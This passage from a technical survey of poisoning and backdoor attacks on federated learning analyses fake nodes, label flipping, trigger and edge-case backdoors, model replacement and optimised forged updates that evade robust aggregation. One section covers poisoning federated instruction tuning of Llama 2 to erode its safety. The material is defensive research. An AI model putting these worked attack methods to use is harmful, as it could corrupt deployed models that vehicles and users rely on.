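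Real systems also draw many more nodes than the simulations did. In the FEMNIST simulation, the server drew 50 nodes per round for 500 rounds. If an attacker held 0.01% of the nodes, the server would draw an average of 0.005 compromised nodes per round, so compromised nodes would appear only two or three times in the whole of training. Gboard draws 6,500 phones per round. At the same 0.01% share, its server would draw an average of 0.65 compromised phones per round, and at least one in about 48% of rounds. Over 3,000 rounds, compromised phones would appear about 1,950 times.

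The aggregation rule determines how much these appearances matter. Under plain averaging, one appearance can ruin the model, so drawing more nodes gives the attacker more chances. *Back to the Drawing Board* also found this effect, and noted it as an exception to the general finding that the size of the draw makes no difference. If the server limits the size of each update, a bigger draw also dilutes each bad update, so the attacker's total influence depends mainly on its share of the nodes.

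The 48% figure therefore does not mean an attacker could wreck Gboard every other round. By February 2023 Google was training Gboard models for many languages, including US English, French and Spanish, with user-level differential privacy, which limits how much any one user's data can affect the model. In the newest version, phones compute no updates, so the relevant ceiling is the one for bad data.

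Google's privacy rules can also force a gap between the rounds a phone takes part in. Daly and colleagues track the maximum number of rounds one device joins and the minimum number of rounds between its appearances, because both affect the privacy guarantee. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, the gap can be at most about 153 rounds before the server runs out of phones. With that gap, one phone could appear at most about 33 times in 5,000 rounds. This rules out attacks that need the same node in successive rounds, if a tampered phone cannot ignore the rule, but it does little against a group of phones that take turns.

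### Small fleets

The ceilings are meant for systems with thousands of nodes or more. The ceiling for forged updates is 0.01% of nodes, so a single compromised device exceeds it in any system with fewer than 10,000 nodes.

A company might inspect power lines with 20 drones, all of which take part in every round. An attacker could bring one down, copy its keys, and either replace its software and return it to service or run the keys on a laptop. The attacker would then have 5% of the nodes, 500 times the ceiling, and be present in every round. If the server instead drew five drones per round, the captured drone would appear in a quarter of rounds and contribute a fifth of the average in each of them.

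A small drone fleet has as few nodes as a cross-silo system, but its drones lack the contracts and security staff that are reasons to dismiss forged updates between silos. They also operate where strangers can reach them. The fleet may be running plain averaging by default, since 11 of the 14 federated learning platforms and simulators listed in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* offer no protection against poisoning. It is sensible to design a fleet of this size on the assumption that an attacker controls at least one node.

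### Fake nodes

*Back to the Drawing Board* assumes that the operator has already prevented Sybil attacks, and argues that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning. That is good advice, but the ceilings therefore apply only to operators who have followed it.

Cao and Gong built their attack for the other case. The attacker runs many copies of the app in phone emulators on ordinary computers. These fake nodes have no real data and know nothing except the shared model that the server sends them. The attacker picks a useless model $w'$, for instance one with random parameters, and in each round every fake node sends

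$$g = \lambda\,(w' - w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the current shared model and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. The subtraction gives the direction from the current model towards the useless one, and $\lambda$ makes the step large. No training is involved, so a fake node costs little to run.

The fixed target makes the attack effective. Cao and Gong compared it with fake nodes that send random noise and fake nodes that try to reverse the model's last step. Under plain averaging, all three attacks reduced the model to random guessing when the number of fakes was 1% of the number of genuine nodes. The results differed when the server used the trimmed mean, a robust rule that discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. With 1,000 genuine nodes, 100 fakes and a server that knew the number of fakes, the fixed-target attack cut accuracy on Purchase by 32%, while the others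 cut it by at most 4%. Cao and Gong suspect that the weaker attacks push the model in different directions from round to round, so their effects partly cancel out.

The attack worked about as well when the server selected 1% of nodes per round as when it selected all of them. Random selection protects a system when compromised nodes are rare, but an attacker can add many fake nodes.

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares fake nodes with compromised real ones and adds a hybrid of the two. The hybrid attacker compromises a few real nodes, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to many fake nodes. The fake nodes use these images to estimate what an honest update looks like, then send the most harmful update they can get past the aggregation rule.

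They priced the attacks assuming that a hacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred has the target app, so each real node costs $100. The results below are for CIFAR10, with the attacker controlling 20% of nodes. The server combined updates by taking the median of each parameter, another robust rule. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, a similar model reached 84.2% accuracy under that rule with no attack.

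| Attacker | Real nodes | Fake nodes | Cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.78% |
| Hybrid | 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.29% |
| Hybrid | 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.49% |
| Compromised only | 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.61% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so one real node plus many fake ones did nearly as much damage as 200 real nodes, at about an eightieth of the price. The compromised node also had poor data, with only one picture of an aeroplane and no examples of three of the ten classes. The prices are assumptions and would differ in another botnet market, but fake nodes would have to become very expensive to change the ranking.

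These attacks need a large share of the nodes, though. To make up 10% of all nodes in a fleet with a million genuine cars, an attacker needs about 111,000 false identities. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) tests a later attack with fakes equal to 20% of genuine nodes, which would be 200,000 in this fleet. An attacker can't enrol that many if each needs a key sealed in a real car, but could if a downloaded app is enough. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that nobody can inject fakes on this scale into Gboard or Siri, but think that applications built on third-party code may be vulnerable.

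### Hijacked software and insiders

Buying or hacking devices one by one has a cost for each device, while hijacking a software update adds almost no cost per device because the supplier's own distribution system installs it. *Back to the Drawing Board* lists hijacking a popular app, or a code library that many apps include, as one way to build a botnet, but it does not base its ceilings on how widely such software spreads.

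Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the 800,000 phones that train a small language model have a hijacked app, and that the app breaks out of Android's restrictions on one in ten of those phones. The attacker then controls 1,600 phones, or 0.2% of the total, which is 20 times the ceiling for forged updates. Breaking out is the difficult part, since Android normally keeps apps from interfering with each other. A car may have weaker barriers between its software components, and a faulty or malicious release from one supplier could reach every vehicle of a given model.

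In the worst case, an attacker gets a malicious update into the application that does the training, and then controls every node that installs it. Robust aggregation rules do not help, because they rely on an honest majority. Protection has to come from the release process, through code review, signed builds and a gradual rollout.

*Back to the Drawing Board* mentions insiders as one of the more plausible ways to reach 10% of nodes or more, but sets them aside on the grounds that an insider with that much access could probably control the server as well. This is a reasonable way to limit a study of malicious nodes, but operators still have to deal with insiders, and some insiders have no access to the server. For example, a technician at a depot that services 40 of a fleet's 1,000 vans could alter the software on all 40 and so control 4% of the nodes.

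### The record of real attacks

None of the studies above on node numbers reports a poisoning attack on a deployed federated system. All their attacks were simulated, mostly on public datasets, and the real poisoning cases that NIST describes involved central systems. The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that deployed systems are safe. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, published in 2026, still calls the practical security of federated learning "poorly understood". A successful attack could also easily go unnoticed. *Back to the Drawing Board* gives the example of a service that could have reached 85% accuracy but reaches 78% to 82% under attack. Its operator has no unpoisoned model for comparison and would probably conclude that the task was hard.

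## What corrupted field data can do

Many attackers can change what a node records but not the software that trains on it. Examples include a driver who brakes at the wrong signs and malware that can write to a photo folder but has no other access. Such an attacker usually needs more nodes than one who forges updates. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that in a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 nodes sending forged updates gave a backdoor a 50% success rate, while an attack using false data needed 400 nodes to reach the same rate. However, false data can reach nodes that nobody has hacked.

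### How real training limits an update

Suppose vehicle $k$ holds $n_k$ images, and its software goes through them $E$ times in batches of $B$. It takes $\tau_k = E n_k / B$ training steps, so its update is

$$\Delta_k = -\eta \sum_{s=1}^{\tau_k} \nabla \ell(w^{(s)}; b_s),$$

where $w^{(s)}$ and $b_s$ are the parameters and the batch at step $s$. If no gradient is longer than $G$, the update is no longer than $\eta E n_k G / B$. The software fixes $\eta$, $E$ and $B$, which leaves the attacker only the images and their number. To reach by training the +3.94 that it forged in the earlier example, vehicle A would need roughly a hundred times as many steps, all pulling the same way.

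Mislabelled data also changes the local model less as the model learns the false labels. With the usual loss for classification, the gradient on the model's score for class $c$ is $p_c - y_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives that class and $y_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The size of this gradient never exceeds 1, and it approaches zero as the model becomes confident in the false label.

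An attacker who can only corrupt training data cannot adjust the resulting update to get past a filter on the server, as someone who forges updates can. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) found in *Attack of the Tails* that training on poisoned images usually moved the model's parameters farther than normal, so Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to the others, rejected the poisoned updates. The same attack got past a rule that only shortens long updates, possibly because the backdoor could build up over many rounds.

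### Flipped labels

Label flipping gives real examples false labels. Random flips lower the model's overall accuracy. An attacker can also relabel one class as another, such as "stop" as "speed limit 80", to teach the model that particular mistake.

Say the shared model gives an ordinary stop sign a 95% probability of being one. A correctly labelled image then pulls the "stop" score up with a strength of 0.05, and a flipped one pulls it down with a strength of 0.95, or 19 times as hard. This advantage does not last, because honest images pull harder as the model gets worse. If a share $\varepsilon$ of stop-sign images carry the false label, and the model cannot tell them from the rest, the pulls cancel when

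$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-p) = \varepsilon p, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p = 1-\varepsilon,$$

where $p$ is the probability of "stop". With 10% of the images flipped, the model still recognises the sign, with 90% confidence. To change the answer, false images have to outnumber true ones. (This assumes that training settles down. A real model can swing the wrong way for a while after a round with many poisoned nodes.) An attacker therefore does best on inputs for which honest nodes have few examples or none.

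The attacker can also alter the image and leave its label unchanged, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv et al., 2026) reports that these "clean-label" attacks often have low success rates because the altered features are too faint for the model to learn well. The attacks are even harder when the target is a physical object, because its appearance changes with viewpoint, background and lighting. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) calls this an open problem and reports progress using digitally poisoned images.

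### An experiment on inspection images

Liu and colleagues combined false labels with altered images and tested the attack on three industrial tasks involving power line faults, steel surface defects, and material textures. They used a conditional generative adversarial network, which trains two models against each other. A generator makes images to match a requested label, and a discriminator classifies each pair of image and label as genuine or fake. The attacker trains the discriminator to accept images of one class, such as corrosion, as genuine when they are labelled as another, such as bird's nest. The generator then learns to produce images of corrosion whenever the attacker requests a bird's nest.

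Eight of the 20 nodes were malicious. In each round, the server drew 10 nodes and averaged their updates. From round 50 of 200, the malicious nodes trained only on generated images. Averaged over the three tasks, the final model put 84% of the attacked class into the class the attacker wanted. The results section shows that this figure is the attack's success rate, although the abstract presents it as the gain over older attacks. Three older attacks, including label flipping, had success rates between 53% and 68%. Overall accuracy fell by about 9 points to 85%, a loss an operator might notice. The power-line test set has only 146 images, so the result for that task is rough.

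The 8 malicious nodes made up 40% of the 20 nodes, but they may have supplied a much larger share of the images in the attacked class. The steel dataset has six classes of equal size. If every node held the same number of images, the malicious nodes would contribute 8 nodes' worth of images to the attacked class and the 12 honest nodes only 2, so 80% of the images in that class would be false. In a fleet of 20 drones, an attacker would still have to corrupt the data of eight.

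### Whole and split triggers

When an attacker uses a trigger, such as a yellow square on a stop sign, honest data does not counteract the poisoned images, because no honest vehicle has images with that trigger. The attacker only has to keep enough ordinary images for the model to still work normally.

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), short for "distributed backdoor attack", proposed dividing the trigger among several nodes. In the fleet, each of four cars would train on images with a different quarter of the yellow square, and the attacker would later put the whole square on a sign. The attack became a standard test for defences and is reputed to be stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than an attack by a single node using the whole trigger. It is not purely a data attack, because the malicious nodes also scale up their updates (*A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning*,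 2023).

The split-trigger attack's reputation rests on an unfair comparison, according to *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026). The original study compared four malicious nodes holding pieces of the trigger with one holding the whole trigger, so the split attack also had four times as many attackers. The paper adds the missing case, four nodes that all use the whole trigger, in a system of 100 nodes with 10 drawn per round. Going from one malicious node to several raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same nodes changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were equally well tuned. Splitting helped when the pieces sat in the four corners of the image, but generally didn't when they sat close together, as in the original attack.

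Some of these runs gave malicious nodes more passes over their data than honest nodes, which requires control of the software. In the main runs on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, every node got two passes. In those runs, the split trigger often failed in small convolutional networks, trailing the whole trigger by up to 56 points, although it did slightly better in simpler networks. An attacker who controls only data may therefore do better by putting the whole trigger on every node.

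Lian and colleagues also found that a single piece of the trigger often works on its own. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece was typically 86% as effective as the whole trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole. A corner of the yellow square might be enough to fool the car, and a defender who tests only the complete square would miss this.

### Rare inputs

A backdoor can work without a trigger if its target is an input that honest nodes almost never see. Wang and colleagues call these edge-case backdoors, and define an edge case as an input whose probability is above zero but no more than some small $p$. In one experiment, malicious nodes labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The honest nodes used the CIFAR10 dataset, which contains aeroplanes but none in Southwest's colours. In the fleet, an attacker might target stop signs lettered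 in Inuktitut, which few of the cars ever pass, and would not have to put anything on the signs.

Rare inputs are also easier to change without disturbing the rest of the model. Consider one layer with weights $W$. The attacker wants new weights $W'$ that leave the output for an ordinary input $x'$ as it was, but shift the output for a rare input $x$ by $d$. Subtracting the first condition from the second gives

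$$(W'-W)(x-x') = d, \quad\text{so}\quad \lVert W'-W\rVert \ge \frac{\lVert d\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

The further the rare input is from ordinary ones, the smaller the change in the weights can be. A smaller change is easier to achieve with real training and easier to hide.

Wang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on image, handwriting and text tasks when 0.5% to 1% of nodes were malicious. The data-only version needed a careful mix of data, and had little effect when the dataset contained too few edge cases or only edge cases. The attack weakened when honest nodes held some of the same rare images with correct labels, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of them.

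More examples of rare signs from honest vehicles would therefore help, provided the server accepts the updates trained on them. When Wang and colleagues gave images of Southwest planes to ten honest nodes as well as the attacker, Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. This blocked the attack but also excluded all the honest updates that could have taught the model to recognize those planes.

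### Triggers that look natural

Researchers have mostly tested backdoors with coloured patches in the corner of an image, which look out of place to a person and may be easier for a defence to isolate. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) instead used an image-editing model to add objects that fit the scene, such as sunglasses on a face or a small blue cap above a stop sign.

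The traffic-sign test had eight nodes with 500 images each, and every node took part in every round. Two malicious nodes each had 100 images of stop signs with a cap, labelled as priority signs. The table compares the attack's success rate when these nodes trained normally on the false data with the rate when they also changed the training objective to strengthen the backdoor and keep their updates close to the shared model. FLAME and FilterFL are defences designed to remove backdoors, and Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several updates.

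| Server's rule | False data only | Training objective changed too |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 96.6% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 63.4% | 98.4% |
| FLAME | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 89.8% | 90.0% |

False data was nearly as effective as the full attack except under Multi-Krum. It was less reliable in a second task, where sunglasses were meant to make the model report black hair. Herath and colleagues conclude that a natural trigger alone is not enough to get past defences consistently. A quarter of the nodes were malicious, which is a lot even for a small system. All the caps were digital edits, so the experiment doesn't show that a real cap on a real sign would work, though that would be easy to test.

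Poisoned data other than images can also look natural. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of models that forecast how a scene will develop, describes an attack that pairs recorded vehicle movements with false future movements that are still plausible for the road.

### One object seen by many honest nodes

In the attacks above, someone tampers with data on particular nodes. An attacker can also change the scene that the devices record, which doesn't require tampering with any node and may not require false labels either.

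In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) used a driving simulator to retrain a model that recognised traffic lights in one town on data from a second town with 37 lights. Beside some of the lights they placed an electronic billboard that showed a dog, a cat or a fish, depending on the colour of the light. All the labels were correct, but the model learned to rely partly on the animals. When the researchers switched the pictures around, accuracy dropped from 98.25% to 77% with billboards at 3 of the lights, to 64% with 9, and to 34% with all 37, which is about chance for three colours. Billboards at 3 lights during retraining still brought accuracy down to 85% when they stood beside different lights at test time.

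This experiment used one model and no federated nodes. Extending the result to a fleet is an inference, but a fairly safe one for plain averaging. As shown earlier, averaging does not necessarily weaken the effect of a set of images when more cars share them. Every car that drove past the billboards would learn the same coincidence and still pass checks on its identity and software.

Robust aggregation may help, depending on how many vehicles saw the object. In a hypothetical example, the false lesson raises one parameter by 0.02 in every vehicle that saw the object and has no effect on the others.

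| Share of vehicles that saw the object | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.006 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.012 | +0.02 |

When 30% of vehicles are exposed to the false lesson, the median removes it completely, but at 60% the median passes it on at full strength, more than plain averaging would, because it treats agreement among most vehicles as evidence of honesty. The median also cannot distinguish a false lesson from a true one with the same exposure, so it would remove a genuine regional road sign that only 30% of vehicles had seen.

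A single billboard is unlikely to reach most of a national fleet, but it could easily reach most of a small one if, for instance, it stood across the road from the depot where a delivery firm keeps all its vans. No experiment described here has tested this with real objects and real vehicles, and the result could depend on weather, camera angle and how often the vans' models are retrained.

### Harmful examples in language-model tuning

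Federated instruction tuning has a similar weakness. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024), ten nodes tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 over 100 rounds. Seven nodes trained on ordinary conversations. The other three trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied, taken from the public safety dataset BeaverTails or generated by another language model. Each node had 500 examples, and the server picked three nodes at random each round, so at least one malicious node took part in about 71% of rounds.

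The table shows how often an automated judge rated answers to harmful requests as safe. LMSYS-Chat and WildChat are collections of real conversations with chatbots.

| Honest data | Harmful data | No attack | Attack, plain averaging | Attack, best of six robust rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.2% | 26.0% | 27.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 66.2% | 11.4% | 16.7% |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.3% | 12.3% | 14.0% |
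| WildChat | Generated | 43.3% | 5.8% | 10.2% |

The robust rules made little difference on this measure. They did somewhat better on a cruder test that looks for refusal phrases, where the largest gain was 15 points. Scores for ordinary helpfulness changed little, so an operator who checked only those could have missed the attack. The attack also worked with 100 nodes, 30% of them malicious.

Ye and colleagues think the rules failed because honest and malicious training are so similar. Both kinds of node train the model to answer requests directly and in detail, but the malicious nodes use harmful requests. The updates did not form separate clusters, and in one test Krum gave two honest nodes no weight. The balance of examples may matter too. If ordinary conversations contain few harmful requests, the honest nodes supply few refusals to counter the attacker's answers.

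The experiment started from a model without prior safety training, and any caution it learned came from the honest nodes, so the result does not show how well a carefully trained assistant would resist. Thirty per cent is also a large share for an attacker to control. But an attacker may not need to control any nodes. In the two 2026 studies of federated instruction tuning described earlier, poisoned examples on honest nodes were enough to plant a backdoor.

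### Caps on each node's data

A cap limits how many examples one node may train on. Under federated averaging, extra data strengthens a node twice, because it increases both the node's weight, $n_k/n$, and the number of steps it takes. Combining the weight with the earlier limit on an update's length gives

$$\frac{n_k}{n}\lVert\Delta_k\rVert \le \frac{\eta E G}{B}\cdot\frac{n_k^2}{n}.$$

For a given total $n$, a node with ten times as much data could in theory have a hundred times as much influence. The ratio will usually be smaller because the gradients shrink as the node learns its examples.

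Caps are easier to enforce against false data than against forged updates. If the training software is intact, it can stop at the limit and report the true count. The server can also ignore any count above the limit. This restricts the weight given to a node that lies about its count, but not the size of the update it sends.

The limit on a node's data has to be fairly tight. *Back to the Drawing Board* tested a limit of 1,000 times the honest average, which is too high to be safe when the server weights updates by amount of data. In a round of 50 nodes, one with 1,000 times as much data as each of the others would have 95% of the weight.

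How much a tight cap helps depends on whether honest nodes have examples of the same input. Suppose an honest car holds $h$ images of stop signs and a malicious car holds $c$ flipped ones. By the earlier calculation, the attacker needs at least half of all stop-sign images to be false, which takes a share of the fleet equal to

$$\frac{h}{h+c}.$$

With $h = 50$ and no cap, an attacker who loads 50,000 flipped images onto each compromised car needs to control 0.1% of the fleet. A cap of 500 images per car raises this to about 9%. These figures assume that all images have equal influence, which is only roughly true when cars take many local steps.

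For a backdoor, $h$ is zero or close to it, so this calculation sets no minimum share. The attacker still needs enough examples for the model to learn the trigger, but does not have to outnumber anyone. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Herath and colleagues, every node had the same amount of data, as it would under a perfectly enforced cap, and the attacks still succeeded. Caps are therefore useful against bulk mislabelling of common objects, but a weak defence against triggers, rare inputs and harmful instructions. They also discard some honest data, since a taxi may reach the limit in a morning. Taking a new random sample of its images each round would waste less.

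A cap per vehicle does little to limit the billboard's effect, because no single vehicle contributes much. A cap per place would be more useful, such as a fleet-wide limit on training images of any one junction. A carmaker that trains centrally can apply this limit if the images include their locations. In a federated fleet, each car can limit its own images of a junction, but the total still grows with the number of cars that pass. The carmaker can count those cars only by learning where its customers drive.

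## What forged model updates can do

Forged updates have no counterpart in central training. Some published attacks use one enormous update to take over the shared model in a single round, while others use updates that look ordinary and work over many rounds.

### Replacing the model in one round

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* introduced *model replacement*. The attacker trains a private copy of the shared model until it has a backdoor and still does its normal job. If the attacker sent the difference between the two models' parameters, averaging would dilute it, so the attacker instead calculates an update that would survive the averaging.

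Suppose $K$ nodes take part in the round with equal weights, so that

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k.$$

The attacker is node $K$ and wants $w_{t+1}$ to equal $X$. Putting $X$ on the left and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_K = K(X - w_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Delta_k.$$

The attacker does not know the last term, which is the sum of the honest updates. Late in training it hardly matters, because honest updates then reflect the quirks of each node's data and mostly cancel out. Dropping it leaves

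$$\Delta_K \approx K(X - w_t).$$

The server divides by $K$, the attacker has already multiplied by $K$, and the shared model becomes $X$.

In an invented example, ten nodes train a model with one parameter, which is currently 0.50. The attacker wants to raise it by 0.40 to 0.90, so it sends ten times that change, +4.00. Late in training, the nine honest updates might be +0.03, −0.02, +0.01, −0.04, +0.02, 0.00, −0.01, +0.03 and −0.01, which sum to +0.01. Early in training, each might be about +0.05.

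| Attacker's update | Sum of honest updates | New value of the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| +0.40 (not multiplied), late | +0.01 | 0.541 |
| +4.00, late | +0.01 | 0.901 |
| +4.00, early | +0.45 | 0.945 |

The right multiplier is the number of nodes in the round when the server weights them equally and applies their full average. If the server weights nodes by their data, the multiplier is one divided by the attacker's weight. If the server applies only part of the average, the multiplier rises accordingly. In the paper's image experiment, ten nodes took part per round and the server applied a tenth of their average, so the multiplier was 100. An attacker who doesn't know these settings can raise the multiplier from round to round and test each new shared model for the backdoor. A multiplier somewhat too small still works fairly well, and one that was too large did not harm the model's ordinary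 accuracy.

### How well replacement worked

In the 2018 image experiment, 100 simulated nodes trained a classifier on CIFAR10, and the attacker tried to make it label cars with a particular feature, such as green paint or a racing stripe, as birds. One malicious node in one round raised the attack's success rate to almost 100% without reducing the classifier's ordinary accuracy. A node that only trained on bad data failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. The test was narrow because it used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs. In a second experiment, on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts, a single forged update planted ten backdoors, each with a success rate of at least 90%.

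Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, reran the replacement attack on CIFAR10 with 10% of nodes malicious and found a success rate of 99.4% under plain averaging, 75.8% under Krum, and 0% when the server scaled down overly large updates. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) still calls replacement highly effective but considers it less realistic, partly because the attacker has to act when the model is nearly finished. A node cannot choose when the server selects it. However, some operators keep training a model for as long as it is in use, which gives the attacker many late rounds in which to be selected.

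An attacker can also trade some force for concealment. The 2018 paper does this by training the malicious copy on a combined objective,

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{anomaly}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on ordinary and backdoored examples together, and $L_{\text{anomaly}}$ measures how abnormal the result would look to the server's filter. A smaller $\alpha$ gives a better disguised and usually weaker attack. If the server merely limits the length of an update to some value $S$, the attacker can scale the update to exactly that length. One node among ten can then move the model by at most $S/10$ in a round, so the attacker needs more nodes or more rounds.

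### Claiming a large dataset

A node can also raise its weight by overstating how many examples it holds, so replacement needs a smaller multiplier. In the example below, nine honest nodes hold 500 images each, and the attacker again wants to move the parameter by +0.40. The last column is calculated without the honest updates.

| Images the attacker claims | Attacker's weight | Update needed |
|---|---|---|
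| 500 | 0.1 | +4.00 |
| 4,500 | 0.5 | +0.80 |
| 40,500 | 0.9 | +0.44 |

An attacker whose update has a weight of 0.9 hardly has to exaggerate it. Limiting the length of updates therefore gives little protection if the server accepts whatever count each node reports, because the attacker can inflate the count instead of lengthening the update.

The simplest remedy is to give every node in the round the same weight, $1/K$, whatever it reports. Dao and colleagues use this version of federated averaging for that reason. They also note that published studies differ on which version to use, so success rates from different papers may not be comparable.

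A drawback of equal weights is that images count for more on cars that hold fewer of them. If a taxi holds 5,000 images and a rarely driven car holds 50, each image on the rarely driven car has roughly 100 times as much influence as one on the taxi. Weighting by the reported count up to a cap, as described earlier, is a compromise. With either remedy, the server still needs to limit the length of updates and check enrolment.

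### Staying within the normal spread

Honest updates differ from one another, and a filter has to tolerate those differences. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed how much harm an attacker can do inside that tolerance. They assumed that the honest values of each parameter follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The attacker trains honestly on the compromised nodes to estimate both, and then every compromised node sends

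$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

for every parameter $j$. No single value stands out if $z$ is around 1, because about a sixth of honest values lie even further out on the same side.

The largest useful $z$ depends on the number of compromised nodes. Suppose the attacker controls 24 of 50 nodes, all sending the same value, and the server takes the median. The attacker's value becomes the median if at least two honest nodes report something higher, since 26 of the 50 values are then at or above it. Baruch and colleagues choose the $z$ with 2/50 of the bell curve above it, which is 1.75. This is too optimistic, because only the 26 honest nodes can report a higher value, and the chance that two or more do is about 28%. The benchmark study *SoK* prints a version of the formula that counts only honest nodes, which gives about 1.43.

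Distance-based filters are also weak against this attack. Let $d$ be the number of parameters, and suppose they all have the same spread $\sigma$ and vary independently. The distance between two honest updates is then about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$, and the distance between a malicious update and an honest one is about $\sigma\sqrt{(1+z^2)d}$. At $z = 1$ the two distances are equal, and the malicious updates are identical to one another, so Krum tends to pick a malicious one. In a model with a million parameters, that update is 1,000σ from the honest average, although no single parameter is off by more than 1σ.

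Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on a small CIFAR10 model that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With 20% of nodes malicious and $z = 1$, the model lost 28% of that accuracy under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan (a combination of Krum and trimming), and 66% under Krum. Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the malicious shift, whereas Krum can use a malicious update undiluted.

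They also used the method to plant a backdoor. The attacker trained the backdoor into a model and then pushed every parameter back to within 0.2σ of the honest mean. With 24% of nodes malicious, a patch in the corner of a CIFAR10 image triggered the backdoor 7% of the time under plain averaging but over 80% of the time under each of the three robust rules. In another run, on handwritten digits, the backdoor also succeeded 100% of the time under plain averaging when the attacker used a larger $z$ and gave the backdoor more weight.

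### Why small shifts add up

If 24% of nodes shift a parameter by 1.5σ, plain averaging moves it by $0.24 \times 1.5\sigma = 0.36\sigma$ each round, or 0.0036 if σ is 0.01. Baruch and colleagues found that this had only a minor effect on a digit-recognition model, but the shift always has the same sign. The table compares this shift with random-sign errors of the same size, and with a case where honest training corrects 5% of the accumulated error each round.

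| Rounds | Same direction | Random direction, typical size | Same direction, 5% corrected each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.036 | 0.072 |

Random errors grow with the square root of the number of rounds, while errors in a consistent direction grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If updates from honest nodes correct part of the accumulated error each round, the error stops growing when the correction equals the attacker's shift. With a 5% correction per round, this happens at $0.0036/0.05 = 0.072$, which is 20 times the shift in a single round and more than seven times the normal spread between nodes. Examining each round separately would reveal only the 0.0036 shift. The 5% is only an illustration, because the actual strength of the correction varies between parameters and over the course of training.

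### Attacks optimised against the server's rule

*A Little Is Enough* uses the same updates whatever rule the server applies. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, instead treat the attack as an optimisation problem for a given rule. Let $s_j$ be +1 if parameter $j$ would rise in this round without an attack and −1 if it would fall. Let $w$ be the new shared model without the attack and $w'$ the one with it. The attacker chooses the forged updates that maximise

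$$\sum_j s_j\,(w_j - w'_j),$$

which pushes every parameter as far as possible against the direction it was about to take.

A small example shows how this defeats the trimmed mean, in which the server drops the lowest and highest values for each parameter and averages the rest. If five nodes send −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.02 for one parameter, the parameter falls by 0.0067. If the node that would have sent −0.02 sends a forged value of +0.03 instead, the server discards +0.03 as the highest value and −0.03 as the lowest. The remaining values average +0.0067, so the parameter rises instead of falling.

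Fang and colleagues attack Krum by moving the whole model a distance $\lambda$ in the wrong direction and searching for the largest $\lambda$ at which Krum still selects the result. The other compromised nodes send near copies so that the forged model has close neighbours. The table shows the resulting error rates for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The attacker controlled 20 of 100 nodes, all nodes took part in every round, and the server knew how many were compromised.

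| Server's rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Forged, seeing only compromised nodes | Forged, seeing every node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Forging updates did much more harm than flipping labels on the same nodes. Letting the attacker see the honest updates made little difference against Krum but considerably more against the trimmed mean. Fang and colleagues accept that an attacker will seldom see those updates and present the last column as an upper bound. When the attacker did not know the server's rule, updates built for one rule still did harm under other rules, to varying degrees.

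Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max attack (2021) does not need to know the rule. As *SoK* describes it, the attacker starts from the honest average $\bar\Delta$, picks a harmful direction $p$, such as the reverse of the average, and sends

$$\bar\Delta + \gamma p,$$

with $\gamma$ as large as possible while the forged update stays no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum, from the same paper, limits the sum of squared distances instead. In a model with many parameters, both limits leave considerable room. Each honest update also lies a long way from the average, but honest nodes deviate in different directions and largely cancel out, while the malicious nodes all deviate in the same one.

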